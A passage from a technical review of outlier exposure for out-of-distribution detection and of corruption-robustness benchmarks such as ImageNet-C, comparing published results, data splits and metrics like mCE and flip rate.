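Outlier exposure also trains the network on a particular collection of outliers, and because it adjusts every weight, the network could easily learn that collection's peculiarities. Testing it on held-out images from the same collection would therefore provide almost no evidence that it detects novelty.

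However, Lee and Kang never trained a classifier on outliers. They fitted scores to the features of networks that were already trained, while outlier exposure changes the features and may create ones that work for many kinds of outlier. The auxiliary outliers usually used in outlier exposure are also far more varied than four or five benchmark datasets, and variety reduced the loss in Lee and Kang's experiments. It would therefore be wrong to subtract 7 or 20 points from published outlier exposure results.

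Many of those results already come from something like the held-out test. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with web photographs as auxiliary outliers, and it became better at flagging emojis, which it can't have done by recognising the source. Results are more doubtful when the auxiliary and test outliers share a source but no classes, as with TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues attribute outlier exposure's lead on CIFAR-100's near outliers to the similarity of these two datasets.

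Researchers could measure this effect by training the same classifier once with TIN-597 and once with equally varied pictures from another source, then comparing the two on Tiny ImageNet. The difference would be the amount by which using TIN-597 inflates outlier exposure's results, though matching the variety of the two collections would take some care.

### A sound division of the data

For outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, a division that avoids these problems could look like this:

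| Data | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | Learning the known classes | 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures |
| Validation pictures | Setting the threshold, choosing settings | 1,000 other CIFAR-10 pictures |
| Test pictures | Measuring accuracy and false alarms | The remaining 9,000 |
| Auxiliary outliers | Outlier exposure | TIN-597 |
| Validation outliers | Choosing settings | Places365 |
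| Test outliers | Measuring detection, once | CIFAR-100, SVHN, MNIST, Textures |

The three groups of outliers share no classes or sources. This rules out Tiny ImageNet, which comes from ImageNet, as does TIN-597. Test outliers may share a source with the known classes, as CIFAR-100 does with CIFAR-10. This makes the test stricter because the detector can only use differences in class to tell them apart.

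The scenes in this example are far outliers, so settings that suit them may not suit CIFAR-100. Researchers could instead tune on artificial outliers, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, or choose settings using only ordinary pictures. Lee and Kang tried the second approach on CIFAR-100 with the best method they knew of, and it did worse than their reference score.

Researchers also need to check the test outliers, or at least a random sample, and remove any that show known classes. They should resize and compress all images the same way, whatever their source. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing results for each outlier class as well as the average, so that readers can look up the kinds of outlier they expect to meet.

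Researchers who have only a few datasets can rotate their roles so that each is held out of training and tuning in turn. This takes little extra computing for a detector fitted to a trained network's features, but outlier exposure requires retraining the network whenever the auxiliary outliers change.

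## What outlier exposure gains, and where the gain stops

Outlier exposure raised the average AUROC of every image and text classifier that Hendrycks and colleagues tested it on in 2018. Later studies mostly confirm the gain for classifiers that sort small images into a few classes. The gain shrinks or disappears for many classifiers with more classes, and for some outliers that closely resemble the known classes.

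### The original experiments

Most of the image classifiers were Wide Residual Networks, a wider version of the common ResNet image network. Hendrycks and colleagues tested each classifier on eight or nine sources of outliers and averaged the results over ten runs. The classifiers of house numbers and CIFAR pictures used the miscellaneous web pictures as auxiliary outliers in training. Those pictures were too blurry for the Tiny ImageNet and Places365 classifiers, which instead used ImageNet-22K, a collection with about 22,000 classes, minus the thousand classes of the standard ImageNet. The outlier score was the negative MSP throughout.

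| Known classes | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, outlier exposure | FPR95, ordinary training | FPR95, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 98.0% | 100.0% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |

Other detectors improved too. DeVries and Taylor's network has an extra branch that estimates the network's confidence. Fine-tuning that branch with outliers raised its average AUROC on Tiny ImageNet from 63.4% to 90.6%. PixelCNN++ had assigned higher probabilities to house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 pictures it was trained on. Its AUROC on house numbers rose from 15.8%, well below chance, to 75.8%, which is still only "fair" on Hendrycks and Gimpel's scale.

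For text, the researchers trained small recurrent networks, which read a passage word by word, and used sentences from Wikipedia as outliers. The average AUROC rose from 82.7% to 97.7% for the newsgroup-topic classifier, from 82.1% to 99.3% for the question-type classifier, and from 61.6% to 89.3% for the classifier that judges whether a film review is positive or negative. Replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg hardly changed the film-review result (90.1%).

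The film-review test is flawed, though, because its "outliers" include other film reviews, from IMDB, and restaurant reviews from Yelp. Most of these can be correctly labelled "positive" or "negative", so they represent covariate shift, not semantic shift. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC from 54.3% to 85.9% for the IMDB reviews and from 54.2% to 92.7% for the Yelp reviews. The network therefore learned to flag reviews it could have classified, which is useful only if the goal is to identify where a text came from.

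### What the averages hide

On CIFAR-100, the average AUROC rose by 14.8 points, but more than half of the gain came from the three artificial test sets, which gained 22 points on average. House numbers gained 15.5 points, and textures and two sets of scenes gained 11 to 13. For CIFAR-10 pictures, AUROC rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%, and AUPR fell from 34.3% to 32.6%.

The Places365 classifier shows the same pattern. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC from 63.0% to 86.5% for ImageNet's objects and from 66.6% to 91.4% for textures. For the 69 unfamiliar types of scene, the most relevant outliers here, the AUROC rose only from 61.5% to 63.1%.

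Outlier exposure still helps with some near outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the CIFAR-10 classifier improved from 87.9% to 93.3%. The Tiny ImageNet classifier improved from 72.8% to 97.9% on pictures of the other 800 ImageNet classes, a surprisingly large gain for such similar images. Tiny ImageNet's pictures are cropped to the main object, but Hendrycks and colleagues cropped the test pictures this way only where they could, so differences in framing may have made some of them easier to spot.

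### The same method on a common benchmark

Zhang and colleagues retested outlier exposure in OpenOOD v1.5 with an 18-layer ResNet. As auxiliary outliers, they used TIN-597 for the CIFAR classifiers and the remaining 800 ImageNet classes for ImageNet-200.

| Known classes | Near AUROC, MSP | Near AUROC, outlier exposure | Far AUROC, MSP | Far AUROC, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03% | 94.82% | 90.73% | 96.00% |
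| CIFAR-100 | 80.27% | 88.30% | 77.76% | 81.41% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34% | 84.84% | 90.13% | 89.02% |

On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure improved detection of near outliers by 1.5 points and worsened detection of far outliers by 1.1. Both changes are several times larger than the spread between training runs, so they are probably real, but the gain is too small to justify collecting and training on 800 extra classes.

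MSP is also a weak baseline. On far outliers, several methods that use no outliers in training did better than outlier exposure. LogitNorm, which changes the training loss to reduce overconfidence, reached 96.7% on CIFAR-10. A score based on the distance to the nearest training images reached 82.4% on CIFAR-100. ASH, which deletes most of a trained network's late activations before computing the score, reached 93.9% on ImageNet-200.

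The 8-point gain on CIFAR-100's near outliers is an average over only two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The resulting 88.3% could mean a moderate gain on both, or almost perfect detection of Tiny ImageNet with CIFAR-10 left at about 77%. The 75.7% in the original experiments and the shared origin of TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet make the second possibility more plausible.

### Does the gain depend on the source of the outliers?

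*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports results by test set for a CIFAR-10 classifier, with Tiny ImageNet as the auxiliary outliers. Plain outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 100.0% on two sets of shrunken scenes, iSUN and the resized version of LSUN, where MSP had scored 89.5% and 91.0%. It missed none of these images at the threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images. On the scenes in Places365, the AUROC rose only from 88.1% to 91.8%, and the network still missed 44.9% of the images at the same acceptance rate.

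All three sets show scenes, so a difference this large can't come from their content. If these are the resized LSUN files with the artificial noise, the network probably learned to recognise a trace of the resizing. Averaging such sets with the others makes outlier exposure look better than it is.

A more direct test is to keep the classifier and change the auxiliary outliers. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, trained an 18-layer ResNet with 300,000 of the miscellaneous web pictures, after removing those that overlap with CIFAR, Places or LSUN. They then repeated the training with YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million photographs. The table gives the AUROC with MSP. In the last four rows, the known classes are some of the classes in a dataset, and the test outliers are other classes from the same dataset or a closely related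 one.

| Test outliers | Ordinary training | 300,000 web pictures | YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 93.7% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Textures | 91.4% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Places365 | 90.8% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| LSUN, cropped | 95.5% | 99.0% | 98.2% |
| LSUN, resized | 94.9% | 98.5% | 94.4% |
| iSUN | 94.3% | 98.6% | 94.5% |
| Held-out CIFAR-10 classes | 91.8% | 96.3% | 90.2% |
| Ten CIFAR-100 classes | 93.8% | 99.3% | 91.2% |
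| Fifty CIFAR-100 classes | 90.2% | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| Held-out Tiny ImageNet classes | 79.8% | 78.7% | 80.5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the method succeeds when the auxiliary outliers resemble the test outliers, which fits only part of the table. Switching to YFCC-15M erased the gain on held-out CIFAR classes and left the network slightly worse at detecting them than after ordinary training. But textures and Places365 scenes became easier to detect, and detection of house numbers hardly changed, so the switch mattered mainly for near outliers and the two resized sets.

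The CIFAR rows could also mean that it helps if the auxiliary outliers look like the *known* data. The web pictures come from the same collection as CIFAR, so the network can't separate them from CIFAR pictures by resolution or compression and has to learn something about their content. YFCC-15M photographs may differ in such superficial ways, and a network that relies on those differences learns nothing useful about an unknown CIFAR class. Hendrycks and colleagues found that Wikipedia sentences worked better after processing to resemble the training text, which is consistent with this reading.

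A shared source is not enough, though. The CIFAR-100 classifier gained almost nothing on CIFAR-10 outliers, even though the known classes, the auxiliary outliers and the test outliers all came from the same collection. ImageNet-200 also had auxiliary outliers from its own source, and it gained only 1.5 points on near outliers. The reason may be that both classifiers have at least a hundred classes, which leaves less room between the known classes for anything unknown, but nobody seems to have tested this separately.

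Poor training settings can also lower AUROC by more than the auxiliary outliers raise it. When Wang and colleagues used the official settings for outlier exposure, with the largest logit as the score, the average AUROC over the six far datasets was 88.0%. With their own settings it was 98.6%, and ordinary training with those same settings gave 94.4%.

On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues found almost no average gain, from 78.7% to 79.6%, while Hendrycks and colleagues had found a gain of 14.8 points. Detection improved by about 10 points each on house numbers and textures, but worsened by 4 to 7 points on the two LSUN sets and iSUN. Part of the disagreement comes from the artificial test sets, which Wang and colleagues left out. Their auxiliary outliers also contained no scenes, because these would overlap with Places and LSUN, although the CIFAR-10 classifier detected scenes well enough without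 training on them.

### Classifiers with many or very similar classes

Wang and colleagues then switched to larger images and a 50-layer ResNet. They trained classifiers on ImageNet, bird species, car models and aircraft models, and used other classes of the same kind as outliers. The table gives the AUROC for the harder half of each test, again with the largest logit as the score.

| Known classes | Ordinary training | Places as auxiliary outliers | YFCC-15M as auxiliary outliers |
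|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.1% | 75.6% | 72.6% |
| Birds | 79.3% | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Cars | 82.2% | 78.7% | 71.3% |
| Aircraft | 82.6% | 79.2% | 66.6% |

Outlier exposure made detection worse in seven of the eight cases, by as much as 16 points. To explain this, the researchers took each set of test outliers and measured the average distance, in the network's features, from its members to their nearest auxiliary outliers. They checked the result with a second, statistical measure of the distance between two datasets. Detection got worse as the distance grew. They also found the nearest neighbours of individual test images among the training data, which were auxiliary outliers in the small-image tests but often weren't in the large-scale tests.

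The neighbour search is weaker evidence than it looks because it used features from networks already trained with outlier exposure. That training moves the auxiliary outliers away from the known classes, so it has already helped the network detect any test outlier that ends up near the auxiliary ones. The distance and the AUROC may therefore measure much the same thing.

The choice of auxiliary pictures may also have directly harmed detection. About 60% of the Places pictures that Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected show an ImageNet class somewhere, and a collection of 15 million general photographs surely contains many birds, cars and aircraft. Training a bird classifier to be unsure about photographs of birds makes detection worse, however near or far the pictures are.

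The ImageNet row also had little room for improvement. Its harder half is SSB-hard, whose mislabelled outliers could limit even a perfect detector to about 79%, and ordinary training already reached 75%. The bird, car and aircraft results are more informative. They also agree with the MixOE tests, in which plain web pictures did little to help detect unknown bird species.

### A larger gain on ImageNet

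Shen and colleagues got better results at this scale using ImageNet-21K-P, a cleaned-up version of the larger ImageNet collection, as the auxiliary outliers. They tested on pictures of plants, textures and two sets of scenes. Plain outlier exposure raised the average AUROC from 76.7% to 81.6%. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary pictures, it cut the share of outliers wrongly accepted from 75.2% to 61.9%. But Mahalanobis++, which scales all features to the same length before measuring Mahalanobis distances, reached an average AUROC of 88.1% without any auxiliary outliers.

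Their own method, RecOE, reached 91.1% with a miss rate of 36.3%. It learns two sets of directions in the space of the network's features, $U_{\text{in}}$ for ordinary pictures and $U_{\text{aux}}$ for auxiliary outliers. To score a picture, RecOE rebuilds its features $z$ (scaled to length 1 and centred) from each set of directions and measures what is lost:

$$E_j(x) = \lVert z - U_j U_j^{\top} z \rVert^2, \qquad S(x) = E_{\text{in}}(x) - E_{\text{aux}}(x)$$

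An ordinary picture should lose little with $U_{\text{in}}$ and a lot with $U_{\text{aux}}$, which gives it a low outlier score. During fine-tuning, the network learns to make these losses small for the matching set and large for the other, while still learning the ordinary labels.

When the researchers froze the network and learned only the directions, the AUROC was 88.2%, no better than Mahalanobis++, so the auxiliary outliers helped mainly by changing the network's features. A version trained with only the directions for ordinary pictures scored 90.6%, close to the full method. A version trained with only the directions for outliers scored 70.1%, so what the auxiliary outliers have in common is apparently a poor guide to other outliers.

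Some of the 91.1% may come from detecting which dataset a picture belongs to rather than whether its class is unknown. RecOE scored 85.7% on Places, but a perfect detector of unknown classes would score only about 70% if the 60% of those pictures that show known classes looked like ordinary ImageNet pictures. In a separate test, Shen and colleagues drew both the known classes and the auxiliary outliers from ImageNet, using 100 classes as known and 800 others as outliers. RecOE's AUROC was then 80.8%, below the 85.8% of plain outlier exposure, although it still missed fewer outliers at the fixed threshold.

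### Networks with broad pre-training

CLIP is a vision-language model trained to match pictures with their captions. It can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with outlier exposure on YFCC-15M, using each of some two dozen datasets in turn as the known data. The relation between distance and detection disappeared. They suspect this happened because CLIP had already been trained on those same 15 million photographs, so treating them as outliers damaged the features it had learned from them.

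Pre-training may also make outlier exposure less necessary. Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP, without any outlier training, detected far outliers for ImageNet much better than a network of the same design trained on ImageNet alone, though the results for near outliers were mixed. DINOv2, which was trained on unlabeled images, did better on both kinds of outlier. Fort and colleagues' pre-trained transformer separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 better than outlier exposure had in 2018, though its pre-training data probably included many of the outlier classes.

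### Apple leaves

Outlier exposure can help a lot when the known classes are narrow. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* fine-tuned an ImageNet network on about 8,500 photographs of apple leaves, healthy or with one of four diseases. It used only 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O as auxiliary outliers.

| Training and score | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, MSP | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
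| Separate yes-or-no output per class, no outliers | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Outlier exposure, MSP | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Fine-tuning with energy margins | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Extra class for outliers | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Before outlier exposure, the classifier was more confident about most flowers than about most leaves. Outlier exposure doubled the AUROC for flowers, but the FPR95 was still 84.7%. A simple change to the output layer, made without any outliers, worked nearly as well on flowers. Using the distance to the nearest training pictures in the original network's features also worked nearly as well, at 81%.

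The study treats the extra class as an upper bound and leaves it out of the comparison, because that network is trained from the start with the outliers labeled. This reason is hard to accept, since outlier exposure used the same 1,600 pictures with the same information. The networks differed in their loss and their starting point. The one with the extra class started from the ImageNet weights, while outlier exposure made small adjustments to a finished leaf classifier. The near-perfect scores suggest that telling leaves from everything else is easy with the right training. The study doesn't include the harder test of an apple disease missing from the training data.

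### The cost in accuracy

Fine-tuning with outliers could make a classifier worse at classifying ordinary pictures, because it lowers confidence in general. The studies all report a small loss of accuracy, but they differ on its size. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

| Study | Known classes | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 94.84% | 94.73% |
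| Shen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 94.84% | 94.51% |
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 95.06% | 94.63% |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 95.45% | 94.16% |
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 77.25% | 76.84% |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 78.69% | 77.16% |
| Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet-200 | 86.37% | 85.82% |
| *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* | Apple leaves | 93.4% | 93.6% |

A loss of 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 means 28% more mistakes. With YFCC-15M in place of the web pictures, Wang and colleagues' classifier kept its accuracy (95.47%) but lost its advantage on held-out CIFAR classes. Auxiliary outliers that resemble the known data may therefore improve detection more, but also reduce accuracy more.

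Shen and colleagues report that accuracy on ImageNet rose from 68.72% to 75.90% with outlier exposure, but the outliers almost certainly did not cause the increase. The 68.72% baseline is oddly low, since the standard pre-trained ResNet-50 that Zhang and colleagues tested has an accuracy of 76.18%. Compared with that network, accuracy with outlier exposure is about 0.3 points lower. The low baseline also affects the detection comparison, because the methods without outliers, including Mahalanobis++, ran on the weaker network and might have scored higher on a better one.

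Training from scratch with outliers improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the original experiments, but it didn't converge reliably on the much smaller set of apple leaves. Even fine-tuning failed on the leaves when the step size and the weight on the outlier loss were too high, because the network began to give every class the same probability for ordinary leaves as well as for outliers. A smaller step size and a warm-up period on the labelled pictures alone fixed this.

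## Testing on artificially corrupted images

ImageNet-C is the standard dataset shift test for poor picture quality. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it by distorting ordinary ImageNet photographs. The distorted pictures need no new labeling, because each keeps the label of its original. The hard parts are choosing the distortions and deciding how to add up the errors.

### How Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C

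"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) tests classifiers on photographs distorted by 15 programs. Each program imitates one common image fault (a "corruption") at five strengths ("severities"). Running them all on the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set gives 75 distorted copies of each photograph, or 3.75 million test images.

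| Family | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a glass panel, a camera moving quickly or towards the object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Falling snow, ice on the lens, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting conditions, local stretching, enlarging a small picture, file compression |

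Where possible, the programs include some randomness, so that no two photographs get the same fog.

The test should measure how well a network handles corruptions it wasn't trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, and to say so clearly if they do. Earlier work had found that a network fine-tuned on one kind of blur didn't generalise to other kinds, so a good score after such training could be misleading. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow other distortions in training, such as uniform noise, along with the usual cropping and mirroring. They also supply four extra corruptions for choosing settings: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changes in colour saturation.

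CIFAR-10-C applies the same 15 corruptions, again at five severities, to CIFAR-10's test pictures. It is small enough for quick experiments.

### Corruption error

Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, an influential deep network from 2012, gets 56.5% of pictures wrong when the brightness changes and 92.3% wrong under impulse noise, averaged over the five severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing a classifier's errors by AlexNet's. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate at severity $s$ of corruption $c$, the corruption error is

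$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Suppose a classifier's error rates on fog are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% as the fog thickens, while AlexNet's are 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%. The classifier's corruption error is the sum of its error rates divided by the sum of AlexNet's, or 250/395, which is 63%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 corruptions. AlexNet has an mCE of 100% by definition, and lower is better.

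A classifier can get a low mCE simply by being accurate in general. To measure the damage done by the corruptions, Hendrycks and Dietterich also subtract each network's error on clean pictures:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

If the clean error rates in the example are 24% for the classifier and 43.5% for AlexNet, the classifier's errors rise by 250 − 120 = 130 points in total and AlexNet's by 395 − 217.5 = 177.5. The relative corruption error is 130 / 177.5, or 73%, and the relative mCE is again the average over 15 corruptions.

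### Why the two measures disagree

ResNet-50 is much more accurate than AlexNet and has a clearly better mCE, at 76.7%, but its relative mCE of 105.0% is slightly worse than AlexNet's. The published figures for each corruption show why. AlexNet's average error rises from 43.5% on clean images to about 79% on corrupted ones, an increase of 35 points, while ResNet-50's rises from 23.9% to about 61%, an increase of 37 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that ResNet-50's better mCE mostly reflects its higher overall accuracy, and that robustness barely changed between the two networks.

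That conclusion depends on measuring the accuracy lost in percentage points. AlexNet classified fewer clean images correctly to begin with, and it kept only about 37% of that accuracy under corruption, while ResNet-50 kept about 51%. Relative mCE also gives an oddly good score of zero to a classifier that calls every picture a dog, because it loses no accuracy under corruption, although its mCE would be about 129%. mCE is the better first measure for choosing a classifier to use. Relative mCE is better suited to testing whether a new design does more than raise accuracy across the board, and some designs did. ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

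The same split appears in newer models that answer questions about pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests these models on 49 corruptions and reports mCE alongside a measure that compares how much each model loses under corruption with how much it gains from seeing the picture at all. Qwen models tend to do well on mCE because they start from high accuracy. InternVL3.5 does worse on mCE but better on the other measure.

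Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives the corruptions different weights. One extra point of error under brightness changes raises mCE 1.6 times as much as one extra point under impulse noise, because AlexNet's error is lower under brightness changes. For relative mCE the ratio is almost 4, since brightness changes raise AlexNet's error by 13 points and impulse noise raises it by 49. SqueezeNet, a small network, has a relative mCE of 117.9%, and nearly half of its excess over AlexNet's 100% comes from JPEG compression.

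Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that any reference model would work. Newer benchmarks use different ones. *VLM-RobustBench* needs a reference model that can answer questions, and *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) lets the user choose one, so an mCE of 70% means something different in each benchmark. Publishing the plain error rate for each corruption alongside the mCE avoids this problem because readers can apply their own weights.

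### Small changes from frame to frame

ImageNet-P tests whether a classifier's answer stays steady when a picture changes very slightly. Each photograph becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames, for instance one in which the picture slides sideways by a pixel at a time. There are ten kinds of change, including tilting, scaling, brightening and snow. The flip probability is the chance that the predicted class changes from one frame to the next, and the flip rate divides this by AlexNet's:

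$$\text{FP}_p = P\left(f(x_j) \ne f(x_{j-1})\right), \qquad \text{FR}_p = \frac{\text{FP}_p}{\text{FP}^{\text{AlexNet}}_p}$$

Here $p$ is the kind of change and $f(x_j)$ is the class predicted for frame $j$. In the noise sequences, each noisy frame is a separate alteration of the clean picture, so its predicted class is compared with that of the clean picture.

When the scale changed gradually, ResNet-18 switched its answer between 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames and AlexNet between 23.5%, so ResNet-18's flip rate relative to AlexNet is 66%. ResNet-50's average flip rate over all ten changes is 58.0%, a much larger improvement on AlexNet than its improvement in mCE. The two tests also give different results for some other networks. For example, adding batch normalization, a common training aid, to VGG-19 improved its mCE but made its answers less steady under several changes. Flip rate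 doesn't measure whether the answer is right, so the classifier that always says "dog" would get a perfect score on this test too.

### Where strong networks stand

The best networks of 2025 make far fewer mistakes on corrupted pictures than ResNet-50. *DINOv3* (2025) compares several large pretrained networks, each frozen and given a final linear layer trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Accuracy on clean pictures | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) |
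|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9% | 31.2 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 |

Published ImageNet-C figures are sometimes mCE and sometimes plain average error, so they need to be compared with care. On either measure, DINOv3's error on corrupted images is at least two thirds lower than ResNet-50's. Its error rate on clean images is about half of ResNet-50's, so in this case the gain on corrupted images is larger than the gain in general accuracy.

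The cause of the gain is harder to identify. SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images, but its ImageNet-C error is about 50% higher. EVA-CLIP is the largest network in the table, with 18 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and has the worst score. DINOv3 and Web-DINO both have 7 billion parameters and were trained on images without labels or captions, yet their scores differ widely.

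Within a model family, larger networks seem to handle corrupted images better. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) reports ImageNet-C errors of 54.3, 42.8 and 31.4 for three increasingly large versions of DINOv2, while clean accuracy rises only from 81.2% to 86.3%. It also describes new networks of the same three sizes, trained to imitate DINOv2 using only ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures. Their ImageNet-C errors were slightly lower, at 50.5, 38.6 and 29.9. The new networks still depended indirectly on a much larger collection, because the DINOv2 networks they imitated had learned from 142 million pictures.

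Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tried to separate the effect of network size from that of the amount of training data. They tested 36 networks on six kinds of altered images, including ImageNet-C, and measured how often each network misclassified the altered version of an image it had originally classified correctly. When they analyzed each factor alone, a tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.2-point lower failure rate, and a tenfold increase in network size with a 13.4-point lower one. Larger networks are usually trained on more data, however, and when the researchers fitted both factors together, the effect of data shrank to 0.5 points, while that of size remained at 12.5.

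These are averages over networks that differ in many other ways, so they can't be used to predict the effect of simply enlarging a network. The best DINOv2 network failed on 10.3% of pictures, and the strongest SigLIP networks did slightly worse despite training on about 155 times as much data. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute this to DINOv2's carefully selected training pictures. They also suggest that poor data held back the CLIP networks, which were relatively weak for the amount of data they had. However, the CLIP networks had to classify ImageNet without any training on it, which probably put them at some disadvantage.

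For smaller networks, changes to the training procedure account for a good part of the progress. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report mCE for several of them on ImageNet-C and two newer test sets. ImageNet-C-bar has ten corruptions that look different from the original 15, and the corruptions in ImageNet-3DCC take account of distances within the scene.

| Network or training method | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-3DCC |
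|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 75.7% | 76.7% | 79.4% | 73.2% |
| Label smoothing | 76.6% | 75.2% | 77.1% | 72.1% |
| AugMix | 76.2% | 72.8% | 74.8% | 70.3% |
| Mixup | 76.7% | 71.7% | 71.4% | 70.1% |
| TrivialAugment | 76.7% | 70.3% | 75.5% | 67.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 80.7% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 62.3% |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern training | 84.0% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 53.1% |

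Each of the four middle rows shows the result of changing one part of the training, presumably of a ResNet-50. Label smoothing sets the target for the correct class a little below 100%. The other three are augmentations, which alter the training pictures. AugMix blends several distorted copies of a picture, Mixup blends two different pictures and their labels, and TrivialAugment applies one random distortion to each picture. The modern procedure combines stronger augmentation with better optimization and lowers ResNet-50's mCE by 10 points. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, lowers it by another 13 points.

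In both modern rows, error on clean images fell by at least as large a proportion as mCE. These gains, unlike DINOv3's, may therefore have little to do with corruption in particular.

A network that scores well on ImageNet-C can still fail in other ways. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, studied six large networks from OpenAI and Meta that summarize a picture as a list of numbers. Everyday edits such as JPEG compression and brightness changes altered these numbers enough that the researchers call the networks generally non-robust. The edits also lowered the accuracy of classifiers that used the numbers.

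### Training that resembles the test

Researchers can easily follow the rule against training on the 15 corruptions and still train on something very similar. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) show this with motion blur in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on pictures made by overlaying several altered copies of the original. None of the alterations was a blur, but overlaying slightly shifted copies produces something that looks like one. Networks trained on shifted and otherwise warped copies became much better at recognizing motion-blurred pictures, while those trained on recoloured copies didn't improve.

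To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues run pictures through a trained network before and after an alteration $t$, and average the change in the network's features to get $f(t)$. The distance from a training method to a test corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a \in A} \left\lVert f(a) - \bar{f}_c \right\rVert$$

where $A$ is a large sample of the alterations used in training and $\bar{f}_c$ is the average of $f$ over examples of the corruption. They use the closest alteration because a network needs only a few similar examples. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, errors under impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

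They then trained a network with each of 512 combinations of nine simple alterations. A smaller distance went with a lower error for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, where the rank correlation was above 0.6, and brightness was one of the three exceptions.

If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions, including checkerboards, sparkles and wave patterns, and kept the ten furthest from the original set to form ImageNet-C-bar. They chose the severities so that a network with standard training would make about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. The table gives average error without dividing it by AlexNet's.

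| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images. On ImageNet-C, which includes three kinds of noise, it did as well as AugMix. On the new corruptions, its advantage over standard training fell from 8.8 points to 1.1, while AugMix kept more than half of its advantage. Several robust networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation didn't show this pattern, so the new corruptions aren't simply harder.

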